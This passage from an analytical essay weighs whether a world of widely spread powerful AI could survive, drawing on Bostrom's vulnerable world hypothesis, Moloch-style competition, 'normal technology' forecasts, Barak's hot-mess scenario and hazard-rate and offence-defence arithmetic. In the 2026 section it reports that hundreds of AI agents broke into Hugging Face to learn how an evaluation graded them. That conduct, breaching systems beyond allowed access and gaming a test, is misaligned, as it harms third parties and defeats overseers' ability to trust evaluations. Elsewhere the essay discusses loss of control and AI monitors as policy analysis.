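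Herd replied that an act can succeed and still be difficult. If stopping the spread would kill many people, careful people will put it off, and the delay may raise the death toll. The worst holder has the same power and fewer scruples. This reply saves the argument by basing it on decent people's reluctance rather than on what their AIs can do, but part of the difficulty remains. Each new holder is another rival to find and defeat, so an attack that would have worked against five may fail against five million. Herd's argument therefore works only if the power of attack grows faster than the number of targets.

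The discussion changed Herd's forecast. He now thought the danger was so obvious that the first groups with general AI would probably try to stop its spread, even at great risk. He concluded that people could survive for a time with a handful of superintelligent AIs under a few governments, but not indefinitely, unless the AIs found ways of cooperating that no human has yet thought of.

Herd hopes that the first government to control such an AI will declare a worldwide moratorium, share the benefits, and enforce the ban with as little force as it can. The government would then use its obedient AI to design a value-aligned one and hand power to the new AI. In the version he sketched for a reader, enforcement includes sabotage abroad and perhaps the assassination of key people in foreign projects. He would therefore reach a benevolent singleton through the kind of unilateral action that Buterin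 objects to. Herd grants that concentrated power has a bad historical record, but he prefers it because he expects the alternative to end with the most vicious holder in charge.

### A technology that destroys its inventors

The attacker Herd describes wants to win, and must survive to enjoy the victory. Someone who only wants to destroy has an easier task, and no amount of generosity or deterrence is certain to stop them.

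Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He attributes this to luck rather than care, and points out that people cannot un-invent a technology.

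Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead have set one off by passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could not have kept this secret for long, because other physicists would have found it too. Governments might have banned nuclear physics and then glass, batteries and magnets, but extortionists, people seeking revenge and people who just wanted to see what would happen would still have destroyed many cities. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic version, civilisation survives without electricity or glass. The police carry out constant raids and may execute anyone who has the banned materials on the spot.

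The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation Bostrom means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition has three parts:

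- States cannot reliably prevent individuals and small groups from doing things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
- No institution can reliably solve global problems of coordination when vital national security is at stake.
- People and states have a wide variety of motives. Many are largely self-interested, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

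The patchwork described in the 2025 sketch has all three features, and it gives everyone in the apocalyptic residual a capable assistant.

The hypothesis covers several kinds of danger, which need different remedies.

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's imagined case | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that the few people who want it can cause it | Nuclear bombs from glass, metal and a battery | Preventive policing in every country |
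| 2a | Powerful actors have a strong incentive to do something enormously destructive | A nuclear war that the side striking first survives | Global governance |
| 2b | A great many actors gain by doing slight damage, which adds up to a catastrophe | Global warming of 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C | Global governance that makes every state do its part |
| 0 | A technology that looks worthwhile carries a hidden risk | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution, if no one less careful follows |

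The danger of Type 1 depends on both how easy an attack is and how much harm it does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably escape. If the same team could make a germ that kills billions, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years. Herd's scenario combines Type 2a with the wide spread of Type 1. That makes it harder to deal with than an ordinary arms race, in which a change of attitude in two or three governments could make war much less likely.

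Making people less destructive would do little to reduce the Type 1 risk. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual, the group of people who would attack, might reduce this risk by only 5 to 10%, because nobody knows whether devastation would take one attacker, a hundred or a million. If the number needed is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range, and one person in a million would attack (about 8,000 people worldwide), the risk is proportional to the base-10 logarithm of 8,000, which is about 3.9. Halving the number of attackers lowers the logarithm to 3.6, a reduction of about 8%. By the same reasoning, AI companies would reduce the risk only slightly by turning away half of the people who want to use AI for mass murder.

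Bostrom calls it an open question whether such a technology exists, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it does not. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, was sceptical that the world is becoming more vulnerable in this way. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, thinks that people will probably discover "recipes for ruin", instructions for doing catastrophic damage that are simple and cheap enough for a small group to follow, and that superintelligence would greatly speed up their discovery. He offers this as an opinion, and suspects that people's views on it depend on their training, since physicists and chemists have seen how much power can be hidden in ordinary matter, such as the two harmless lumps of metal that made the Hiroshima bomb, while economists have had less reason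 to think about it.

Nielsen adds that whether a recipe is ruinous depends partly on what defences exist when someone discovers it. A germ that would kill an unprotected population may be harmless to an immune one. This supports Buterin's programme of building defences first, which Bostrom has also long recommended. But Bostrom thinks that if destruction still has the advantage over defence when technology has advanced as far as it can, building defences first only delays the danger. Nielsen's extreme example is a cheap way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface. He considers it implausible, but no filter or vaccine would protect against it.

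### Policing the whole world

Bostrom thinks a vulnerable world could still be saved through preventive policing and global governance. He argues that stopping technological progress altogether would be unrealistic and a catastrophe in itself, and that changing human motives would require transforming human nature.

Bostrom illustrates what intensive policing might look like by imagining that everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record continuously. AI interprets the recordings and alerts an officer to anything suspicious. The officer can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. If the tags cost about $140 per person a year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of global output. Global governance would also be necessary, because someone could release a plague in a single state that declined to monitor its citizens, perhaps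 out of respect for privacy. The system would have to exist in advance, at least on standby, because a dangerous technology might be used within hours or days of its discovery.

The obvious objection to stronger surveillance and global governance is that they would help a tyrant. Bostrom accepts most of this. He says that better social control could protect despots from rebellion, that an intolerant majority could use surveillance to impose its views on everyone, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might end political progress for good. Even a system kept on standby would make oppression more likely. He therefore doesn't judge whether these measures would do more good than harm. He claims that the vulnerable world hypothesis adds a reason in their favour, roughly in proportion to how likely the hypothesis is to be true.

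This conclusion is modest, and the definition of devastation makes it less decisive than it may seem. Bostrom sets the threshold well below extinction because he thinks that even people who distrust surveillance would accept much more of it to prevent destruction on that scale. That is plausible if they can end the surveillance later. But a world could recover from losing 15% of its people and not from a permanent tyranny, so someone who takes a long view might refuse the surveillance. However, the devastation might happen more than once. In Bostrom's alternative history, survivors remember or rediscover how to make the bomb, and rebuilding makes them vulnerable again. The choice may be between a risk of permanent tyranny and a series of disasters without time to recover fully between them.

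The policing that the hypothesis requires only has to stop acts that nearly everybody condemns, and the governance only has to settle disputes that could devastate civilisation. In principle, a singleton with very few rules could do both without watching everything. However, catching someone who is mixing a poison at home means looking into every home, so a government with few rules could still be extremely intrusive.

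### What competition wears away

Scott Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, describes how people can end up living in a way they all hate even without the kind of tyrant Naam fears. He imagines a country where everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and must join in killing anyone who breaks this rule or fails to enforce it. Each person obeys for fear of the others, so no dictator is needed. If such traps are possible, having no ruler doesn't guarantee freedom.

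Moloch was an ancient god to whom people sacrificed children, and Alexander uses the name for a process in competition. Competitors striving for one thing, such as profit or military strength, get a chance to gain more of it by giving up something else they value. Those who refuse lose ground to those who accept, and eventually disappear. Once all the survivors have made the sacrifice, nobody has an advantage and everyone is worse off. The process then starts again with another value. Alexander's examples include arms races, cancer, and governments that cut taxes to attract business from one another.

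He gives four reasons why competition has not already destroyed everything people care about. There have been resources to spare. Physical limits have protected people, since even the harshest master has to let workers eat and sleep. Competitors often succeed by supplying things people like. And people can coordinate, for instance by passing laws. He expects that only coordination could last, because technology can use up the spare resources, replace human workers with machines, and let competitors succeed without supplying what people want.

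The coordinator has to be free from competition itself. A king isn't enough, because his country would still compete with countries that accept fewer limits, and he would compete with his own generals for power. Alexander wants to put a "Gardener" over the entire universe, a superintelligence that promotes human values and that nothing can outcompete. This would be a singleton, and the outcome would depend on whether it had the right values. A worldwide agreement strong enough to do the same job would be close to a singleton too.

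The argument's first premise is that giving up the value makes a competitor stronger. Often it doesn't, as when a dishonest firm loses its customers. Zvi's reply, *Moloch Hasn't Won*, explains why the premise may hold more often as competition intensifies. People who care about only one goal will take resources from everything else, and the harder they pursue that goal, the more they will take.

Competition must also be close to perfect, so that nobody can put any resources into other goals and survive. Real competitors usually have some slack from patents, loyal customers or distance from their rivals. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander seems to assume complete selfishness, and that niceness would win if people were only 95% selfish. That may be true of a fixed group of people. But if the unselfish 5% puts them at a disadvantage, competition would remove it over time, so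 the objection works only where there is slack or where niceness is not a disadvantage.

The argument also requires that the competition lasts and that falling behind is fatal. Consider two communities that start out equal. One reinvests everything it can and grows by 5% a year. The other spends a tenth of what it could reinvest on art and leisure, and grows by 4.5%. The first will be 100 times as large as the second after about 965 years. In an economy driven by AI, where they grew by 100% and 90% a year, this would take about 90 years. But the second community keeps growing in both cases. It loses what it has only if the first can take its land and energy, or outbid it for them. If property were secure, the second could remain a small and contented part of a much larger world. How far this applies when the competitors are AI systems depends on what people own and whether they can keep it.

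Finally, the competitors must be unable to agree on a limit and enforce it. The same problem arises in Bostrom's Type 2b, where each polluter does only slight damage. But people can measure the damage from global warming, whereas they may not agree that a lost value was worth keeping, especially if those who prospered never cared for it.

### A sudden end or a slow loss

Herd expects a single attack to end the post-proliferation world, and most of Bostrom's scenarios end in much the same way, so peaceful years are weak evidence against these scenarios. If the chance of catastrophe were 1% a year, a world would have about a 90% chance of avoiding one in its first decade, and its inhabitants could easily conclude that they were safe. Better evidence would be how much a serious attack costs compared with the defence against it, whether anyone can build up power in secret, and how often people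 with the means to kill on a large scale have tried to.

Alexander predicts a loss that people could observe as it happened. They could check whether less cautious developers gain customers, whether people's share of income keeps falling, and whether laws against harmful competition survive. A decade in which people kept their share would weaken his case much more than a decade without a catastrophe would weaken Herd's. A slow loss also leaves time to respond, although it may never produce a shock that gets governments to act.

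Strong defences would help with both dangers, but not equally. They would make a surprise attack less likely to succeed, and they would let a community that grows slowly keep its territory. But they would not stop its members from voluntarily handing more and more of their work and decisions to whatever is cheapest, so a plural world could become very good at surviving attacks and still lose most of its value over a century or two.

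## The case that it would be merely messy

Some people accept that a post-proliferation world would be dangerous but expect it to be neither a utopia nor a dystopia. Those who call such a world messy don't all mean the same thing by the word, and they disagree about how likely humanity is to survive in it. They therefore don't share a single position, even though calling the world messy sounds like a compromise between the pluralists and their critics.

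### A verdict on the survivors

The 2025 sketch claims that its patchwork is realistic and worth planning for, but not that it would be good. Its author considers extinction the most likely result, so "a mess" describes only the worlds in which people survive.

Suppose that extinction is worth 0, a utopia 100 and the patchwork 50, and that people have a 40% chance of surviving proliferation. Letting AI spread then has an expected value of 20. A dull and restrictive singleton worth 30 would be a worse place to live than the patchwork, but it would be the better choice if it were certain. Letting AI spread would be better only if the chance of survival were above 60%.

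The condition also limits what readers can learn about resilience from the sketch. Its societies keep backups and adapt quickly because societies without those habits have died out. The sketch is therefore not good evidence that constant attacks make societies robust, because it includes only the survivors.

The patchwork may not last, either. One reader of the sketch expected that somebody would eventually find a way to blow up the sun after leaving for other stars. Other groups would move far away for safety, and sooner or later one of them would expand as fast as it could, because numbers and military power would be its best protection.

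The "merely messy" verdict is more useful as a guide to preparation. Backups of essential systems would be useful in a messy world, and they also make people more likely to survive long enough to live in it. That is a reason to build them even if the chance of survival is small.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, are far more hopeful. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which had profound effects without producing a utopia or a catastrophe. In slides of the same title, Narayanan sums up the future of work as "Everything will change yet mostly stay the same."

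Narayanan and Kapoor aim to describe the median outcome, the middle one if all possible outcomes were ranked from worst to best. If extinction is more likely than not, as the sketch's author may believe, then the median outcome is extinction, so the two forecasts differ much more than they seem to. A median also hides the extremes. A 10% chance of extinction would hardly change it, but would matter enormously to anyone deciding whether to let AI spread. They decline to estimate that chance because they think there is no record of similar events or precise enough model to base a number on. They prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, whichever view of AI turns out to be right.

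Their forecast rests on the long delay between inventing a technology and reorganising society around it. Developers have to turn new methods into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to change, which takes longest. When electricity arrived, factory owners replaced their steam engines with electric generators and gained little. The large gains came about 40 years later, after owners had rebuilt their factories around the assembly line and changed how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan and Kapoor see early signs of a similar delay with AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like), but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

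If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, powerful AI could be everywhere long before it transforms much. A million people might own a model capable of running a hospital before any hospital let it. Institutions would have decades to adjust, and the harms would resemble those of the Industrial Revolution, which brought dreadful working conditions as well as growth. They expect AI to worsen inequality, destroy jobs in some occupations, and weaken the press and democracy. They consider these harms extremely serious but unlikely to threaten humanity's existence.

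However, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change its ways. Slow adoption is therefore a good reason to expect employment to change gradually, but not a reason to expect safety. For safety they rely on resilience, a society's capacity to absorb harm and keep its essential functions.

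### Resilience or nonproliferation

The alternative to resilience is nonproliferation, or limiting the number of parties with powerful AI through export controls, licences or bans on open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the knowledge needed to build such models is already widespread and that training keeps getting cheaper, so governments would need ever harsher measures to enforce the limits. Restrictions would also leave more people dependent on the same few models, so one flaw could affect them all. In the 2000s, for example, computer worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine) spread widely because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. If a restricted model leaked, a society that had relied on the restriction would have no other defence.

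In the May 2026 essay, they add that restrictions can delay the spread of dangerous abilities by a few months at most, because open-weight models are so close behind closed ones. They accept that a short delay might help defenders, but they think a government that wanted a longer one would end up controlling which models and research anyone could publish.

Their own remedy has a similar weakness. Some of the measures they recommend, such as early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, would help however AI develops. Others, including open-weight releases, could make a superintelligence harder to control. They advise governments to pursue these cautiously and be ready to change course, but a government that changes its mind about open weights can only stop future releases.

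The early internet shows the kind of mess Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind. For a time attackers had a huge advantage, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Software makers responded with safer browsers, automated testing and rewards for people who reported flaws, and the internet remained open. The transition was painful, but people could learn from each attack because none was fatal. They don't expect the transition to AI to go smoothly by default either, and they name schools, hospitals and power grids among the systems at risk. Protecting these takes laws, money and cooperation between agencies, which they admit the American government has been bad at providing.

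### What changed in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor have become more cautious about safety. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), they wrote that controlling AI systems without aligning them did not seem particularly hard. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published that September, describes control as an unsolved problem that will need adequate investment to keep up with AI's abilities.

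The 2025 guide maintained that the framework would hold even if AI systems began to improve themselves, because many limits on their power lie outside the systems. Narayanan qualified this in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a conference talk from July, where he called the framework correct "unless and until" a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement, makes AI's future effects very different from its past ones. He takes this possibility seriously but is not particularly worried by it, and he denies that any laboratory achievement could suddenly put everyone out of work.

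Evidence about this condition is beginning to appear. *Iron Makes Iron* cites a November 2026 study by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The study found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. But Anthropic commissioned the study and redacted the most useful evidence, and some sceptics think the company's fast-growing spending on computing power explains its progress. A doubling of speed is not the kind of break Narayanan has in mind, and it concerns what models can do rather than their effects on society. Still, it makes his condition more important than it seemed a year earlier.

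Narayanan and Kapoor say that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong. Their moderate forecast is therefore not a cautious average of the extreme ones. They describe a world with much more advanced AI than today's but say they do not know what would come after it, so they offer no view on whether a plural future would last.

### Living together without agreeing

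A world where people disagree about values need not be a failure. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues reject the assumption that reasonable people would all reach the same values given enough time and information. They point out that many moral disagreements persist despite education and debate. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, though they write in their own names.

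They borrow their image from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing a huge quilt of many colours. Each patch is a community with its own norms. The stitches are the conventions and institutions, such as traffic laws, courts and legislatures, that let people live together without sharing values. Politicians from opposing parties can pass a law together, and someone who loses a lawsuit may accept the ruling because the court followed a fair procedure.

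AI systems would fit into this world by following the norms of each setting. A system that helps comedians might offer a rude joke that would be unacceptable from a technical-support assistant. Communities would shape the AI they use, and users, developers, platforms and regulators would share authority over it. Leibo and colleagues hope for what is effectively a plural future, though they don't call it that. They see the fundamental danger as one party or close alliance gathering enough power to destabilise the whole arrangement.

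However, the spread of powerful AI could weaken what holds societies together. Leibo and colleagues say this includes habit, self-interest and a sense of legitimacy, but also coercion, such as the American federal government's enforcement of racial desegregation. That took a central authority that could overrule local ones, which a plural future would lack. They also suggest that communities could adapt a common AI model while its provider maintained the basic safety limits, which a provider can do with a closed model but not with published weights.

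Social norms also work best on people who care about approval or fear punishment. Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, the few who would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves, may care about neither. Leibo and colleagues want decentralised ways of correcting AI systems that grow stronger when someone tries to manipulate them, but this is more a goal than a worked-out design. Their argument gives good grounds to think that people with different values can share a world, but it is less reassuring about people who want to destroy it.

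### How a mess becomes a disaster

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist with posts at Harvard and OpenAI, uses "hot mess" for something much worse. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), he supposes that the arrival of general AI has gone very badly and asks what might have caused it. His best guess is that many lesser troubles combined, with no single cause. Barak expects a good outcome overall, so his mess is conditional on things going wrong, whereas the sketch's is conditional on people surviving.

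Barak compares the hot mess to the outbreak of the First World War. No government intended a four-year global conflict, but underlying tensions and an immediate trigger produced one. His imagined equivalent goes roughly as follows.

1. People blame AI for heavy job losses, and public hostility slows the construction of data centres.
2. Computing power becomes scarce, so companies reserve it for their most profitable customers, and inequality grows.
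3. Terrorists use AI in a serious but not catastrophic attack. The American government panics and stops the general release of new models.
4. The best AI is now available only to laboratories and national security agencies. Rumours spread about its powers, and China gives up open-source models for an intensive secret programme.
5. One side comes to believe that it has a large but temporary lead, and it is tempted to strike first.

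The troubles in this story are much like the ones Narayanan and Kapoor expect. The disagreement is about what these troubles might add up to, which depends on how much each one raises the chance of the next. Suppose a disaster requires five troubles. If each has an independent 10% chance, all five occur in one case in 100,000. If the first has a 10% chance and each of the others has a 50% chance once the previous one has happened, all five occur in one case in 160. These numbers are invented, but they show why we can't assume a series of harms is survivable just because each one is.

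In Barak's scenario, terrorists with access to AI set off the panic, but restricting AI to governments and laboratories leads to the final arms race. This illustrates the trade-off he sees between control and distribution. Control means limiting access to the best models and to research about them. It can stop terrorists from getting dangerous help, but it also gives a few people an advantage over everyone else. Distribution means giving many people access and making governments' and laboratories' use of AI more transparent. Citizens, journalists and courts can then check those in power, but misuse is harder to prevent.

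He doubts that either extreme would work, and the mixture he prefers depends on the danger. In computer security, where he expects AI to favour defenders in the end, he puts at least as much weight on distribution as on control. With biological weapons he is less sure who has the advantage, and would restrict what models reveal to gain time for better defences. In general he wants restrictions to address specific, measurable risks, because he would not call a future good if an AI or a small unelected group controlled it, even if everyone were well off.

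Barak wants to keep advanced models widely available while AI monitors watch for misuse. He suggests that a North Korean intelligence officer might try an American model if the worst outcome were a refusal, but not if the attempt might expose the whole operation. Such monitoring works only while the developer runs the model, so Barak's compromise applies to a world where many people can use the strongest AI but its developers still control it.

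### Three meanings of "messy"

"Messy" might mean middling in value. In such a world, hackers shut down hospitals a few times a year, wages are unequal and elections are ugly, but most people are glad to be alive. Nearly everyone's life is worth about 50 on the scale used above. Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to this meaning, since they expect AI to bring large benefits along with the familiar injustices of industrial societies.

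"Messy" might also describe great variation between places or times. If half the world's people live in regions worth 90 and half in regions worth 10, the average is again 50, although nobody lives in a region worth 50. Much then depends on whether people can move. If half of those in the bad regions could move to the good ones, the average would rise to 70. The sketch's patchwork of many kinds of society suggests this meaning, although its author does not say how good or bad the societies would be. Variation over time is different because people cannot move to a better period, and a bad enough period may be the last.

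"Messy" might also mean that the world cannot be ranked against the alternatives. Suppose one place is a strict religious community with almost no crime, and another is an open city where fraud is common but people live as they please. Someone who cares most about piety or safety will prefer the first, and someone who cares most about freedom will prefer the second. If no common standard can settle the matter, a score of 50 for either place would be meaningless. Leibo and colleagues come closest to this view. They point out that even a goal like preventing extinction requires choices about which parts of human life to preserve, and that many cultures put sacred values above survival. But they never claim that a plural world is impossible to rank, and they clearly prefer one that holds together to one that breaks apart.

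Barak uses "hot mess" for a way of reaching disaster and has no doubt that the result would be bad, so his use of the phrase fits none of these meanings.

These meanings of "messy" raise different questions about a post-proliferation world. If its value is middling, the main question is whether the alternatives are better. If no common standard exists for comparing its benefits and harms, adding them up will not settle the choice. If its value varies greatly from place to place, much depends on whether the bad places can ruin the good ones.

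## Whether defence can hold when anyone can attack

In a plural future, a great many parties would have the chance each year to cause a catastrophe that ends it. How long such a future is likely to last depends on its hazard rate, the chance that this happens in a given year. A short calculation shows what determines the rate and how good the defences would have to be.

### The arithmetic of survival

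Suppose N parties hold AI that could help them attempt a world-ending attack. Each has a chance p of attempting one in a given year, and a fraction f of attempts gets through every defence. If the parties act independently, the chance that nobody succeeds that year is (1 − p × f)^N. When N × p × f is small, this is close to 1 − N × p × f, so the yearly chance of a successful attack (the hazard rate) is about N × p × f.

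If there are a million holders and each has a one-in-a-million chance of attempting an attack in a given year, the world faces one attempt a year on average. If 1% of attempts succeed, the yearly risk is 1%, and the chance of a century without a successful attack is 0.99 to the power of 100, or 37%. If one attempt in ten thousand succeeds, that chance is 99%. The risk depends on the number of holders multiplied by the chance that each one tries and the chance that an attempt succeeds, so a tenfold rise in the number of holders cancels a tenfold improvement in defence.

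Even the safer of these two worlds has only a 37% chance of lasting ten thousand years. A constant annual risk, however small, eventually ends the world that faces it, so a world can last only if its risk keeps falling. Suppose the risk is 1% a year for the first decade and halves every decade after that. The risks for successive decades are then about 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, which add up to 20%. The chance of surviving for ever is e^−0.2, or about 82%.

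The hazard also has to fall fast enough. If it were 1% a year in the first decade, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third and so on, it would never stop falling, but the sum of the yearly hazards would grow without limit. That world would have about a 60% chance of lasting a thousand years and a 30% chance of lasting a million, but no chance of lasting for ever.

The spread of AI makes the hazard harder to reduce. If the number of holders doubles every decade, p × f has to fall by three quarters each decade to halve the hazard.

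### Where independence fails

Attacks affect one another and often depend on the same weaknesses. Suppose there are a hundred attempts a year, each with a 1% chance of success. If their outcomes are independent, at least one succeeds in 63% of years. If they all succeed only when a single shared weakness is present, and it is present in one year out of a hundred, there is a successful attack in only 1% of years.

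Attackers can also make one another more harmful. One may publish a method that others copy, or several attacks at once may exhaust hospitals and repair crews that could have coped with any one alone.

Defenders can learn from attacks that fail. If 1% of attempts get through, an average of 99 fail before the first success. Suppose defenders learn enough from each failure to cut the fraction that gets through by a twentieth. The chances of success over all future attempts then add up to 0.01 ÷ 0.05, or 20%, and the world again has an 82% chance of surviving them all. But if half of all attempts get through at the start, an average of only one fails before the first success. Learning therefore helps most where defences are already strong.

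Nobody knows the true values of N, p and f, and this uncertainty makes long-term survival more likely than the average hazard suggests. Suppose the hazard is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9% a year. The chance of surviving a century is about 90% at the low hazard and 15% at the high one, which averages to about 53%. If the hazard were known to be 1% a year, the average of the two, the chance would be 37%.

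### A model of how long civilisations last

In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, the physician Sotos (2017) uses much the same arithmetic to ask why astronomers have found no other civilisations. In his model, E parties can each end their civilisation, and each has a yearly chance P of doing so, whether from hatred, folly or incompetence. Every attack in the model succeeds, so defence can help only by reducing E. The median survival time is about 0.7 ÷ (E × P) years, or about 70 years if E × P is 1% a year.

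To gauge how large E might become, Sotos counted the people who had published scientific papers on genetic techniques. He found more than 1.5 million over eight years, almost 180,000 of whom had written at least five papers. He accepts that far fewer people engineer organisms, but thinks a few innovations could quickly raise E to 10,000. If each of those people had a one-in-ten-million chance a year of using the technology, civilisation would have a median survival time of about 700 years, and a 1% chance of ending within the first ten. Growth in E of 1% a year would cut a median survival time of 600 years to about 190.

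The number of authors is an actual count, but P is a guess, and the results depend on it just as much. If P were one in a million, the 700 years would become 70. Sotos also claims that any spread around the average value of P shortens survival. This is true when P differs between holders, since one holder who is certain to attack is enough to end everything. But uncertainty about a P that all holders share lengthens expected survival, as in the example of the two possible hazards.

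An earlier model by Cooper, which Sotos describes, is less reassuring than it may look. In it, humanity lasts 8,000 years on average, with ten billion people who each have a one-in-ten-million chance a year of releasing a germ that kills about half the population. But these figures imply about a thousand releases in the first year, so the population would collapse almost at once. For most of the 8,000 years, only a remnant would be left, too small to produce many attackers.

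Sotos gives several reasons why defence might not catch up. If a million different attacks were possible and each took a year to counter, civilisation could be exposed for a million years, even if every defence worked. Defenders also have to distribute a remedy before the disease spreads, and someone has to decide in time to use it. He adds that no government has ever trusted its people enough to let them each decide when to take a countermeasure. Buterin's d/acc programme, which relies on local and personal defences, would need something close to that trust.

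### When more effort on both sides helps the defender

Whether f falls as AI improves depends on the offence-defence balance, the relative ease of attacking and preventing attacks. Better AI helps both sides, but Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) show in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that the balance can shift even when both sides increase their efforts equally. For example, extending a wall from half a border to the whole border far more than doubles its value, because invaders can no longer go round it.

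Their main example from computing is the zero-day, a software flaw that an attacker has found and the defenders have not. Suppose a program has *V* flaws, of which the attacker finds *a* and the defenders find *d*, each at random. The attacker can then expect *a* × (1 − *d* ÷ *V*) zero-days. The table shows the result for a program with ten flaws.

| Flaws each side finds | Zero-days the attacker can expect |
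|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

As both sides put in more effort, the attacker benefits until each side finds half the flaws, and after that the defender benefits. According to Garfinkel and Dafoe, this pattern arises when four conditions hold: a defender who fully covers a weak point can stop an attack there, the defender can cover every weak point with enough investment, the attacker can find gaps until then, and the attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point.

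Missile defence probably doesn't meet the condition that the defender can cover every weak point. If a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting, 4% of the missiles get through. The number that get through rises from 4 in an attack of 100 missiles to 40 in an attack of 1,000, so a larger contest favours the attacker even if the ship always has two interceptors for each missile.

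The zero-day model has one attacker, but a world with widely spread AI would have many. Suppose defenders have found 90 of a program's 100 flaws. An attacker who finds a tenth of all the flaws will find one zero-day on average, out of the ten flaws the defenders missed. If a thousand such attackers search independently, together they will almost certainly find all ten. Defences that are adequate against a few attackers can therefore be almost worthless against a great many. But if enough of those thousand people report what they find, they help the defenders find all the flaws.

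The model also leaves out new flaws. Programmers add them with every new version, so defenders gain a decisive advantage only if they find most flaws faster than new ones appear. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that highly optimised tools may find the same flaws whoever uses them. Automation should then help defenders, because attackers would find fewer flaws that defenders had missed.

They leave attacks with germs to future research. Covering every weak point would probably be the hardest of the four conditions to meet against such attacks, because vaccines often protect against only one disease, and even a simple virus has an enormous number of variants, though few of them would work. Air filters and protective equipment come closer because they work against many germs, including unfamiliar ones, but they protect people only where somebody has installed them or handed them out.

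The most dangerous time could be while the balance between attack and defence is shifting. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states and finds that they do best when defence has a large advantage and worst when attackers have a moderate one. In the moderate case, they need expensive arms to keep the peace, and the wars they do fight are large. When attackers have a very large advantage, wars are likely but tend to be quicker and smaller, which is not reassuring if a single attack can end the world.

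Perhaps these shifts are smaller than the models suggest. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, argues that new technology rarely upsets the balance, partly because a graph of deaths in conflict has no obvious long-run trend. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* replies that such deaths don't measure the balance. The objection is sound because deaths also depend on how often people choose to fight. For example, nuclear weapons made it far easier to destroy a city, but no state has used them to do so since 1945.

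### The adaptation buffer

Defenders have an advantage if they learn about a new danger before most attackers can use it. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls this period an "adaptation buffer". It begins when it becomes clear that the most advanced models have, or will soon have, a dangerous ability, and ends when models with that ability are widely available.

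Toner thinks governments can realistically keep track of the most advanced AI because developing it takes enormous computing clusters. Keeping a fixed ability, such as helping a novice make a dangerous germ, out of everyone's reach is much harder, because the cost of reproducing it falls quickly. She imagines a world where a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Real bombs need enriched uranium, and Kapoor and Narayanan point out in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that this has made limits on nuclear weapons at least partly enforceable.

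She suggests that developers could lengthen the buffer by delaying the release of open models with new dangerous abilities, and that researchers could lengthen it by getting better at predicting those abilities. Defenders could use the time to train the operators of essential services, plan for recovery from large cyberattacks, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment. Toner offers these measures as examples and says she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) also calls adaptation a crucial complement to changing what AI systems can do.

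The buffer between a dangerous ability's first appearance and its wide availability gives full protection only if defenders adapt before it runs out. Suppose a new ability appears every three months, becomes widely available after six, and takes defenders twelve months from its appearance to counter. Each ability then leaves people exposed for six months, so there are always two widely available abilities that defenders have not yet countered. Defenders eventually counter each one, but the hazard never falls because new ones keep replacing them. If defenders could adapt within six months, there would be no exposure.

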